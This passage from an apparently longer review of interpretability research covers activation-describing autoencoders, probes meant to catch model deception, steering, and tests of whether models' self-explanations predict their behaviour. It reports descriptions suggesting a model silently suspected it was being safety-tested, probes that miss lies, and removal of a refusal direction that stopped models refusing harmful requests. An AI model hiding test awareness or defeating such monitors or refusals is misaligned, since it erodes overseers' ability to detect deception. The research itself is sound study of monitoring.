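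An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supports this explanation. They deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it most, but deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. A description therefore earns more reward with a false statement that is roughly on topic than with no statement. The differences were too noisy to tell which individual claims were true.

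A description can pass both a recognition test and a generative test even if most of its checkable claims lack support, because both tests score the description as a whole. Someone who wants to rely on one sentence has to check that sentence separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

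The two studies got different results on whether training makes confabulation worse. In Anthropic's Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In the three smaller models, it rose by up to 11 percentage points as the reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and judges, and either could explain the difference in results.

Flow-NLA changes what the reward can detect. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description correctly says "horizontal". The two remaining possibilities average to zero, so the reconstructor has no better guess than before. For activations and guesses of length 1, the smallest expected error is

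2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Here μ is zero with or without the description, so the error is 2 either way and a true, informative statement earns nothing. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also gets a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" settles the matter and earns a reward. This lowered confabulation in all three models, but most of the checkable claims remained unsupported. Lek and colleagues also caution that other differences between the runs may account for part of the improvement.

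None of these judges can check a claim about what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem with descriptions implying that Opus 4.6 suspected a safety test. They could not observe the suspicion, so they checked whether the descriptions mentioned it more often when it was more likely. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any token's description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing evaluations. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate of flagged transcripts. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, but it doesn't establish how often the model suspected a test.

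### Writing text that excites a direction

In November 2026, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a model to produce example text in place of a description. The model receives a direction v, which may be a recorded activation, an SAE feature or a steering direction, and writes a short text x. The score is

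s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the activation of the model under study at token t, and the cosine is 1 if the two point the same way. *SAEExplainer* also starts from a feature's direction, but its trained model writes a label and a separate writer produces the text. Activation inversion skips the label. Anyone can check its output by running the model under study, with no need to trust a reconstructor.

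On activations recorded from Qwen3.6-27B, a single synthesised text scored higher than the best passage in a 10-million-token corpus 92% of the time. For 512 SAE features, the best of eight texts activated the feature 89% of the time and exceeded the corpus maximum 31% of the time. For the rarest quarter of features, the best of eight activated the feature only 62% of the time.

A text can score highly and still have the wrong subject. In one test, the model under study read a question about the capital of the largest island nation, and the researchers took the activation at the final "at". Seven of eight synthesised texts correctly named Indonesia, but their scores came from the word "at", and the activation on "Indonesia" hardly matched the direction. An NLA's descriptions of the same activation named Australia or New Zealand and reached about the same cosine. On another question, where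 the unstated country was Brazil, the NLA's descriptions named Brazil every time, while seven of the eight synthesised texts named Jamaica.

To test whether synthesised text leads to better feature labels, De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 sets of examples from different sources and had it write a label from each. Claude was then the judge in a detection test with 20 corpus passages that activated the feature and 20 that did not.

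| Source of the examples | Detection | Firing passages accepted | Other passages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.81 | 71% | 91% |
| Synthesised text | 0.68 | 38% | 99% |
| NLA descriptions | 0.67 | 37% | 96% |
| Corpus examples of a different feature | 0.50 | 7% | 94% |

Labels from synthesised text are too narrow. For one feature, the strongest synthesised texts were all about analyses that had identified dozens of known compounds or similar, and the label described that template. The corpus examples, which included disease genes and a cancer drug, led to a label about scientific findings in general, which scored 0.88, compared with 0.62 for the narrow one.

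De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn that their test favours the corpus labels, because the test passages come from the same kind of text as the examples behind those labels. If a feature also fires on text that people rarely write, covering that text does not improve a label's score. They did not run the reverse test, with synthesised texts as the positives. They also did not have a writer produce new text from each label, a test on which narrow labels usually do well.

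The choice of test passages is probably only part of the explanation. The synthesised texts for a feature resemble one another more than corpus passages do, perhaps because the training reward has no term for variety. Picking the most varied texts out of 64 barely helped. The corpus examples were also longer, so Claude had almost twice as much text to work from.

### Models that label their own features

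A model can also learn to write labels by training directly on existing ones. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to label SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received a feature's direction and learned to reproduce its Neuronpedia label. The researchers then tested each model on new features and on full activations, which it had never seen in training. A judge rated each new label's similarity to Neuronpedia's, and the researchers also scored the descriptions by simulation. All scores are out of 100.

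| Model that writes the label | Similarity to Neuronpedia's label | Simulation, features | Simulation, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Copying the label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |

Neuronpedia's own labels scored 43.3 on simulation, so the trained model's labels were at least as good by this measure. The trained model also needed few examples, reaching 71% of its final similarity score with 0.8% of the training features, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B.

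Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can. But similar internals seem to be enough for labelling features. The row for Llama 3 8B shows that a different but closely related model did equally well. The researchers also found that a model explains another better the more similar their activations are, and Llama 3.1 70B improved a great deal once they had trained a conversion between its activations and those of the smaller model.

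They found the same pattern when models had to predict the effect of an intervention. Given a question with a hint such as "Hint: B", Qwen3-8B learned to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. Its predictions were exactly right 83% of the time, up from 9% before training. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, was exactly right 58% of the time.

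But the feature labels went through only recognition tests. A model that learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels will also learn to write overly broad labels, and the similarity score rewards this.

### Use at Anthropic

When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used NLAs mainly to suggest explanations, which researchers then tested by other means. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. The computation required limits wider use, because an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every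 token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, towards research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output may reveal less. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly. The team has also put much work into investigating cases of AI misbehaviour, where the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

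## Concept probes: classifying examples, facing newly written ones, and steering

The simplest monitor that inspects activations directly is a probe, a small classifier that reports whether a concept such as deception is present. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, train one for each layer of a model, roughly as follows:

1. Collect texts with and without the concept, run the model on each, and record the activation h at the last token.
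2. Set y to +1 for texts with the concept and −1 for the others, and find the weights w and the constant b that minimise the sum below.
3. Repeat this for several values of λ and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a separate set of texts.
4. Measure the accuracy on a third set of texts.

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is small when the score w·h + b has the right sign on most texts, and the second keeps the weights small. A positive score means the probe classifies the text as an example of the concept. Dividing w by its length gives a direction v in the activations. On the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, such probes recognised sarcastic headlines 93.4% of the time and hate speech 77.0%.

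High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain something that separates the two sets of texts. The claim that a direction "represents deception" also implies that the probe will still be right when deception occurs without whatever accompanied it in the training texts. On a stronger reading, it implies that the model uses the direction, so that moving the activation along it makes the output more or less deceptive. Held-out accuracy is a recognition test and settles neither claim. Researchers can test the first claim with newly written inputs and the second by steering the model and examining the new outputs.

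### How a probe can learn the wrong property

Suppose a user asks a model to state a fact, and the researchers insert a true or false statement as the reply. Only the true replies follow the instruction, so a probe can separate the two groups by truth, by obedience or by a mixture of both.

Suppose truth shifts the activation by 1 along one direction and obedience shifts it by 2 along another, with the signs reversed for false or disobedient replies. The penalty on large weights makes the probe's weight on each direction proportional to the shift. A true, obedient reply then scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and a false, disobedient one scores −5, so the probe classifies both correctly. But if an instruction calls for a false answer, a true reply scores 1 − 4 = −3 and a false one scores 3, so the probe classifies both incorrectly.

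*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports inversions of this kind in a game where a deceptive instruction requires the model to give a rival false answers. Probes fitted on trials with an ally identified the true answer in the middle layers and inverted only in later ones. The paper recommends scoring one unchanged probe across all conditions and reporting its results alongside those of probes refitted in each condition. If a refitted probe succeeds where the unchanged one inverts, the activations still contain the true answer, and the unchanged probe was reading the wrong direction.

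A probe can do well on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on and still fail on other kinds. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for several kinds of truth and lying all had an AUC above 0.95 on held-out examples of their own kind. One probe, trained on a particular kind of lying, had an AUC of about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

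A probe's performance also depends heavily on seemingly minor choices in its training data. Researchers often train deception probes on a pair of contrasting instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. A single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for that.

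### Lie detectors on newly written questions

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested published probes on lies told in character. Starting from a few human-written examples, an AI agent wrote about 100 yes-or-no questions for each of 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three language models answered every question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. After filtering by a judge and by hand, 8,916 answers remained. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as a helpful assistant.

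In the first version of the test, each answer follows the system prompt (the model's opening instructions) that produced it. Every lie therefore comes after a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", and a probe can succeed by detecting the prompt. In the second version, the researchers put the true and false answers after the same character's prompt, so only the answer differs.

They also wrote three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the obedience test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

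| What the probe was trained on | Own prompts | Same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
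| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two of the probes that did well on the first version did worse than guessing once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The obedience test was even harder. Only one of the existing probes scored above 0.5 on it, and that probe had ranked most answers backwards on the first version.

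The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added training questions whose system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, so that obeying the prompt no longer meant telling the truth. As they point out, this makes the probe's perfect score on the obedience test unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the same-prompt test is better evidence, because the probe learned from facts about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols and had to judge answers by astrologers and phrenologists. That test is still not entirely new to the probe, because the true answer goes against the system prompt, as it does in the added training questions.

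A probe that passes these three tests may still respond to another correlate that none of them isolates. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three, including the one for obedience, but its AUC in the same-prompt version was only 0.171.

Researchers can also keep the concept fixed and change the surroundings. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, wrote prompts that look deceptive but involve no attempt to deceive, such as requests for sarcasm, "wrong answers only", a translation of a deceptive line or an actor's rehearsal of one. Two published deception probes often raised false alarms on these, which suggests that the probes respond to falsehood or a deceptive setting rather than to an intention to mislead.

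These two studies disagree about whether a probe should flag false statements that a character believes. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false beliefs as honest because the character isn't trying to fool anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues want a medieval physician's false beliefs flagged because the user would be misinformed whatever the reason. No probe can pass both tests on such cases, so before writing new ones, a researcher has to decide whether the probe should detect falsehood or intent to deceive.

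### Steering, and a success that proves nothing

To steer with a probe, researchers replace the model's activation h with h + αv as it generates text, where v is the probe's direction and α sets the strength. If the direction controls the concept, the text should express the concept more.

It is tempting to check this with the probe itself. But since v is w divided by its length, the probe's score after steering is

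w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α‖w‖

Steering raises the probe's score by α‖w‖ whatever the model does next. Gao and colleagues choose α for each activation so that the probe's probability reaches 0.9999, or 0.0001 when they steer away from the concept. They report a success rate of 1.000 on four datasets, in both directions. This rate isn't evidence about steering, because a probe trained on randomly assigned labels would succeed just as often. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that changing the probe's score doesn't guarantee a good result in the text. They also had a language model judge 300 steered continuations of neutral film prompts, with the steering method hidden. Their probe gave stronger control of sentiment than a rival method in this test, which is evidence about steering.

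*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, November 2026) avoided the circularity by having the model reread the finished text with steering switched off. It computed directions for mathematical concepts such as "group" or "ring" by subtracting average activations. Steering moved the reading by up to 0.21 standard deviations, but a judge comparing the steered and unsteered texts scored the difference in content between 0.00 and 0.01. Inserting a single sentence about the concept moved the reading by 0.15 standard deviations and raised the judge's score to 0.33. So the judge could detect a small amount of relevant content, and steering had changed the text in some other way that affected the reading.

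### Why reading and steering come apart

A good classifier often uses parts of the activation that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose one position in the activation holds the concept plus some noise, and another holds only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second position from the first to cancel the noise. But steering along the probe's direction also lowers the second position, which holds nothing about the concept. Subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it gives a direction that changes only the first position. In earlier experiments that Gangloff cites, this difference of means steered better than the weights of the best probe.

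A direction can also be accurate and lie where later layers ignore it. In October 2026, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small steering step into three factors. Let r be 1 for each word that expresses the concept and 0 for every other word, and let Jv be the change in each word's output score caused by a small step along v. Then

change in the probability of the concept's words ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

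The standard deviations and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The factors are:

- *Capacity*, σ(Jv), is how much the step changes the output at all. Most of the model's sensitivity lies in about 1% of the dimensions of the activation, and which ones they are depends on the context.
- *Responsiveness*, σ(r), is how easily the context lets the concept appear. If the concept's words have a total probability P, it equals √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is one half and 0.01 when P is one in ten thousand. The same step then has a fiftieth of the effect.
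- *Alignment*, corr(r, Jv), is whether the step raises the concept's words or other ones. If it is negative, steering suppresses the concept.

One of their examples is the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". A direction for "green" has an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" but 0.14 at the end of the prompt. Capacity is highest at the end, yet steering at the earlier word has 3.2 times as much effect on the probability of "green" as steering at the end.

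Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Shafran and Geva then trained probes restricted to high-capacity directions. For each concept, they found the 128 directions to which the output is most sensitive on average, and after every training step they removed any part of the probe's weights outside them. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The steering score, which combines a judge's ratings of how well the text expresses the concept and how fluent it is, rose by a median of 118% on Gemma 2 9B, 57% on Qwen 2.5 7B, 23% on Mistral 7B and 17% on Llama 3.1 8B.

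Much of the information an ordinary probe uses therefore helps with prediction but is nearly useless for control. The restricted probes improved on ordinary probes, but those are a weak baseline for steering. The restricted probes often did about as well as a difference of means, which takes much less compute.

### Detection and steering on the same concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) scores detection and steering on the same concepts, so the two can be compared. For detection, a method has to separate texts that express a concept from texts that don't, including some that come close. For steering, a judge gives the output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. This penalises the easy way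 to get a concept into the output, which is to steer so strongly that the model repeats the concept and ignores the question.

Difference of means was among the best detectors, with an average AUC of 0.942, and linear probes were close behind. SAE features reached 0.695. But asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by finetuning, and the directions that detected concepts well did much worse.

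The SAE results depend partly on the labels. Wu and colleagues used features with labels from Neuronpedia, and a wrong label makes a feature look bad at both tasks, since the judge looks for a concept the feature doesn't represent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead labelled features of Gemma 2 9B by matching each feature's activity to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, using a version of the F1 score. They then dropped features with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common finetuning method, though still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength for each feature separately, whereas *AxBench* used one strength for all, so better labels explain only part of the gain. Their result is also weak evidence about an average feature, because they kept only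 the best matches.

Recognition scores only weakly predicted steering scores in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The study trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three models and gave each SAE a recognition score for its feature labels and an *AxBench* steering score. Ranking the SAEs by each score gave a Kendall's τ of 0.298, which is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The SAE with the better recognition score therefore also steered better in about 65% of pairs.

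Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word when amplified. This roughly doubled the steering scores, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. Among these features the correlation fell to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that recognition scores are no guide to the features that matter most for control. That may be too strong, because they compared the steering scores of a few selected features with a recognition score for the whole SAE. This comparison wouldn't show whether the selected features had unusual recognition scores themselves.

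### Does a detector need to steer?

Failed steering may not matter for a monitor, just as a thermometer is useful even though moving its needle doesn't warm the room. Gupta and colleagues agree that failed steering does not refute a direction's usefulness for detecting a behaviour, though they think it weakens the claim that the direction causes that behaviour.

The objection is right, and given Shafran and Geva's factors, a single steering failure is weak evidence even against the causal claim. Steering can fail because the concept had almost no chance of appearing in that context, or because the researchers intervened at the wrong word. Researchers need to try several contexts, positions and strengths before concluding that the model doesn't use a direction.

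A company that relies on a probe as a detector has to show that the probe still works in new situations, and high accuracy on held-out examples doesn't show that. The "Did you lie?" probe had an AUC of 0.901 when each answer kept its own prompt and 0.328 when the prompts were the same. For a monitor, new cases that break the usual correlations are more informative than steering, because a probe that steers successfully can still miss lies in practice.

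Steering matters when the claim is about how the model works. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which researchers removed a direction for refusal from the activations of several models. The models then stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general ability tests barely changed. The stable scores are as important as the loss of refusals, because damaging a model in almost any way can also stop it from refusing properly.

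### What triggers a feature and what it does

A label for an SAE feature can correctly describe the text that activates the feature but be wrong about how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplify it, the model writes about war. Either kind of evidence alone could lead to an incomplete label, such as "business competition" from the activating sentences or "war" from the output. Considered together, the sentences and the output suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war".

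Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of labelling a feature. The usual way starts from the texts that activate the feature most. The other two start from the model's output. The first of these multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into word scores, then lists the words whose scores the feature raises or lowers most. The second amplifies the feature on random texts and lists the words whose scores change most. A language model then writes a label from either list.

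For triggers, they used the comparison of means between written and neutral sentences. For effects, they had the model continue three open-ended prompts at four strengths while they amplified the feature, and did the same with two random features. A judge saw the label and the three sets of texts and chose the set that fit, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. (FADE's faithfulness score also tests a label against the effects of steering.)

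Labels made from triggers did better on the test of triggers, and labels made from effects did better on the test of effects, in some cases by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three sources did better than any one of them on both tests. For Gemma 2, combinations beat the best single method by 6% to 10%. The exception was a method that writes several labels from the triggers and keeps the one with the best simulation score. It came first on the test of triggers, probably because it optimises for performance on that test.

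Part of the gain on triggers may come from length. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer label gives the writer more chances to include something that activates the feature. This can't explain the gain on effects, where the judge must match a label to whole sets of texts. Simply joining the separate labels worked best in that test.

They also compared the labels made from triggers with those made from effects by hand, for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, as with the "war" feature. For another 23, the label made from effects was a broader version of the one made from triggers, and for 13 the two had no clear connection. So a label made from triggers often leaves out something about what the feature does, even when it passes both tests.

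Labels based on a feature's effects can also help to find inputs that activate it but appear in no recorded text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as never activating. For each one, they had a language model write 150 sentences from the effect-based labels and built another 1,450 short sequences from the words that the feature most affected. At least one input worked for 62% of the features in the model's main stream of activations and 9% of those in its MLP layers, which add to that stream. This is a weak test, because each feature had 1,600 chances to activate. Only 70 features activated on any of the 150 sentences, while 423 activated on a single word placed after the marker that opens a text.

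## Self-explanations: can a reader predict the model's other answers?

The simplest way to find out why a model gave an answer is to ask it. Anyone who accepts low income as the reason for a refused loan will expect the model to approve the same application with a much higher income. If it still refuses, the explanation was wrong or left something out. An explanation's *simulatability* is how much it helps a judge make such predictions. Researchers measure it as follows:

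1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose follow-up questions, which resemble the first one but differ in some details. Papers often call these counterfactuals.
3. A judge sees the original question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicts how the model will answer the follow-up.
4. The judge predicts again, this time with the explanation as well.
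5. The model answers the follow-up questions, and the researchers count the correct predictions.

The score is the difference in the judge's accuracy,

gain = Acc(with explanation) − Acc(without explanation)

A judge who already predicts well has little room to improve, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − Acc(without explanation))

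For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, explanations raised the judges' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%. This is a normalised gain of 35%, meaning that the explanations removed about a third of the judges' errors. A negative normalised gain would mean that the explanations made the judges less accurate.

### Why the questions have to be new

In earlier tests, the judge often had to predict the same answer that the model had explained, which is too easy because an explanation usually reveals the answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) instead tested whether a judge could predict the model's answers to other questions. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, the explanation implies that it would also answer "yes" for penguins. A set of recorded answers may contain no question about penguins, but someone who reads the explanation can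 easily write one.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco seldom eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but a reader who relied on it would have expected GPT-4 to answer yes.

Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten follow-up questions from each explanation. Judges then decided which answer the explanation implied, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it implied none. With n questions left, they computed two scores:

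precision = (number of questions on which the model gave the implied answer) / n

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two of the n questions)

Precision resembles the generative accuracy of a feature label. "All birds can fly" loses precision on penguins, just as an overly broad label loses accuracy on "won't". Generality measures the variety of questions an explanation covers. "Humans do not eat meat" covers more varied questions than "Muslims do not eat pork". An explanation that applies only to near copies of the original question could have perfect precision and still be of little use.

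The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. With human judges, precision averaged about 80%. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the score detects bad explanations. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (correlation 0.01), although people agreed moderately about plausibility (0.39).

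Chen and colleagues did not test how well the judges could predict without the explanation. On yes-or-no questions, guessing is right 50% of the time, and a judge who knows the subject may do much better without any explanation. We therefore can't tell from a precision of 80% how much the explanations helped, which is why later studies compare predictions made with and without them.

### Explanations of ordinary answers

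Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. The tasks included predicting whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and choosing whom a car should hit. In most pairs, the follow-up question used another record from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two details, such as the patient's age. Five language models served as judges.

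Explanations helped the judges predict all 18 models. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain from 11% to 37%. The normalised gain varied more between topics than between models, averaging 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a normalised gain of −30% on the dilemmas.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five judges predict the model's answer wrongly after reading it. This happened for roughly 6% to 15% of questions, depending on the model. These figures may overstate the harm, because they include questions the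 judges would have got wrong without the explanation.

Explanations may help people much less than they help language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) ran the test on StrategyQA with two language models and 28 people as judges. Explanations raised the weaker language model's accuracy by about 0.31 and the stronger one's by about 0.15. The people, who judged explanations from GPT-4, improved only from 0.614 to 0.634, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

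So the explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

The language-model judges' gains from explanations may also be too high. These judges could answer that a prediction was impossible to infer, and without explanations the weaker one scored only 0.405 on one kind of follow-up question, which is worse than guessing. Part of its gain may come from attempting a prediction more often when it had an explanation. On the questions that people also judged, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so its gain is weak evidence of how much explanations helped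 people.

### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) looked at behaviour that is hard to explain. The researchers ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out responses that it found unexpected. Claude then edited the prompt to find the cause, and they measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

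For example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, the model gave the wrong range for the function's output. When Claude renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The names had apparently misled the model, because the function used "max" as a multiplier, not an upper limit.

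A judge reads the original conversation and a description of an edit, then predicts whether the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers kept only edits that changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15. Many of the edits that made little difference had seemed promising to Claude, so a judge cannot dismiss them as irrelevant.

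Karvonen and colleagues asked two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their behavior, and gave the explanations to five judge models ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The judges predicted the models' other answers no better with the explanations than from the conversation alone.

The researchers then trained both models on the explanations from the investigations. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest judges but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations named specific causes confidently and were often wrong. Suppose, for example, that the explanations point to the right prediction 70% of the time and a judge always follows them. A judge who would have been right 60% of the time alone gains 10 percentage points, and one who would have been right 80% of the time loses 10.

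Tools that read activations did no better. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits on Gemma 3 27B with an AUC of 0.814 from the conversation alone. With an activation oracle, an NLA or labelled SAE features, its AUC was between 0.808 and 0.812. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the NLA lowered the AUC from 0.793 to 0.654. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. A judge found an explicit causal statement in the NLA's descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

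Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. When a model predicts heart disease from a patient's record, the obvious explanation, based on well-known risk factors, is probably close to the truth. Behaviour that a screening model flagged as unexpected is more likely to have a cause that isn't obvious. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first in the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

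Neither sample represents everything a model is asked to explain. Asking about a routine decision is closer to what Mayne and colleagues tested, while someone investigating a strange failure should expect results more like those from August.

### What the judge can predict unaided

The same explanations can improve a judge's predictions a lot or a little, depending on how well the judge predicts without them. The table shows the five judges Mayne and colleagues used. A false alarm means the judge predicted that the model would change its answer, but it didn't.

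| Judge | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | False alarms without | False alarms with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

The two best judges gained about 5 points of accuracy and the others 11 or 12. Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. If the models kept their answer on 65% of the follow-up questions, the 18.4-point drop in Qwen3-32B's false-alarm rate would add 0.65 × 18.4, or 12 points, to its accuracy. That would account for its entire gain, so the explanations would not have helped it on the questions where the answer changed.

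A drop in false alarms can reflect real information, for instance if the explanation shows that the patient's age didn't matter. But a list of reasons for the original answer may also make any judge more likely to predict that answer again. It would be useful to compare the judges who see explanations with a rule that always predicts "same answer as before", which needs no explanation. If the rule does as well as they do, their gain is no better evidence for the explanations than a high fuzzing score that a mark-counting rule can match.

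Hong and Roth's results count somewhat against this worry. On StrategyQA, explanations generally made the language models acting as judges less likely to repeat GPT-4's original answer, especially when that answer was wrong.

A model's answers to the same question can vary between runs, which also limits the score. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests should account for this variation and not treat a single run as conclusive. Mayne and colleagues estimated its effect for two models by asking each follow-up question many times. A judge who always predicted the model's most common answer would reach a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were 36% and 35%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

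### Choosing the follow-up questions

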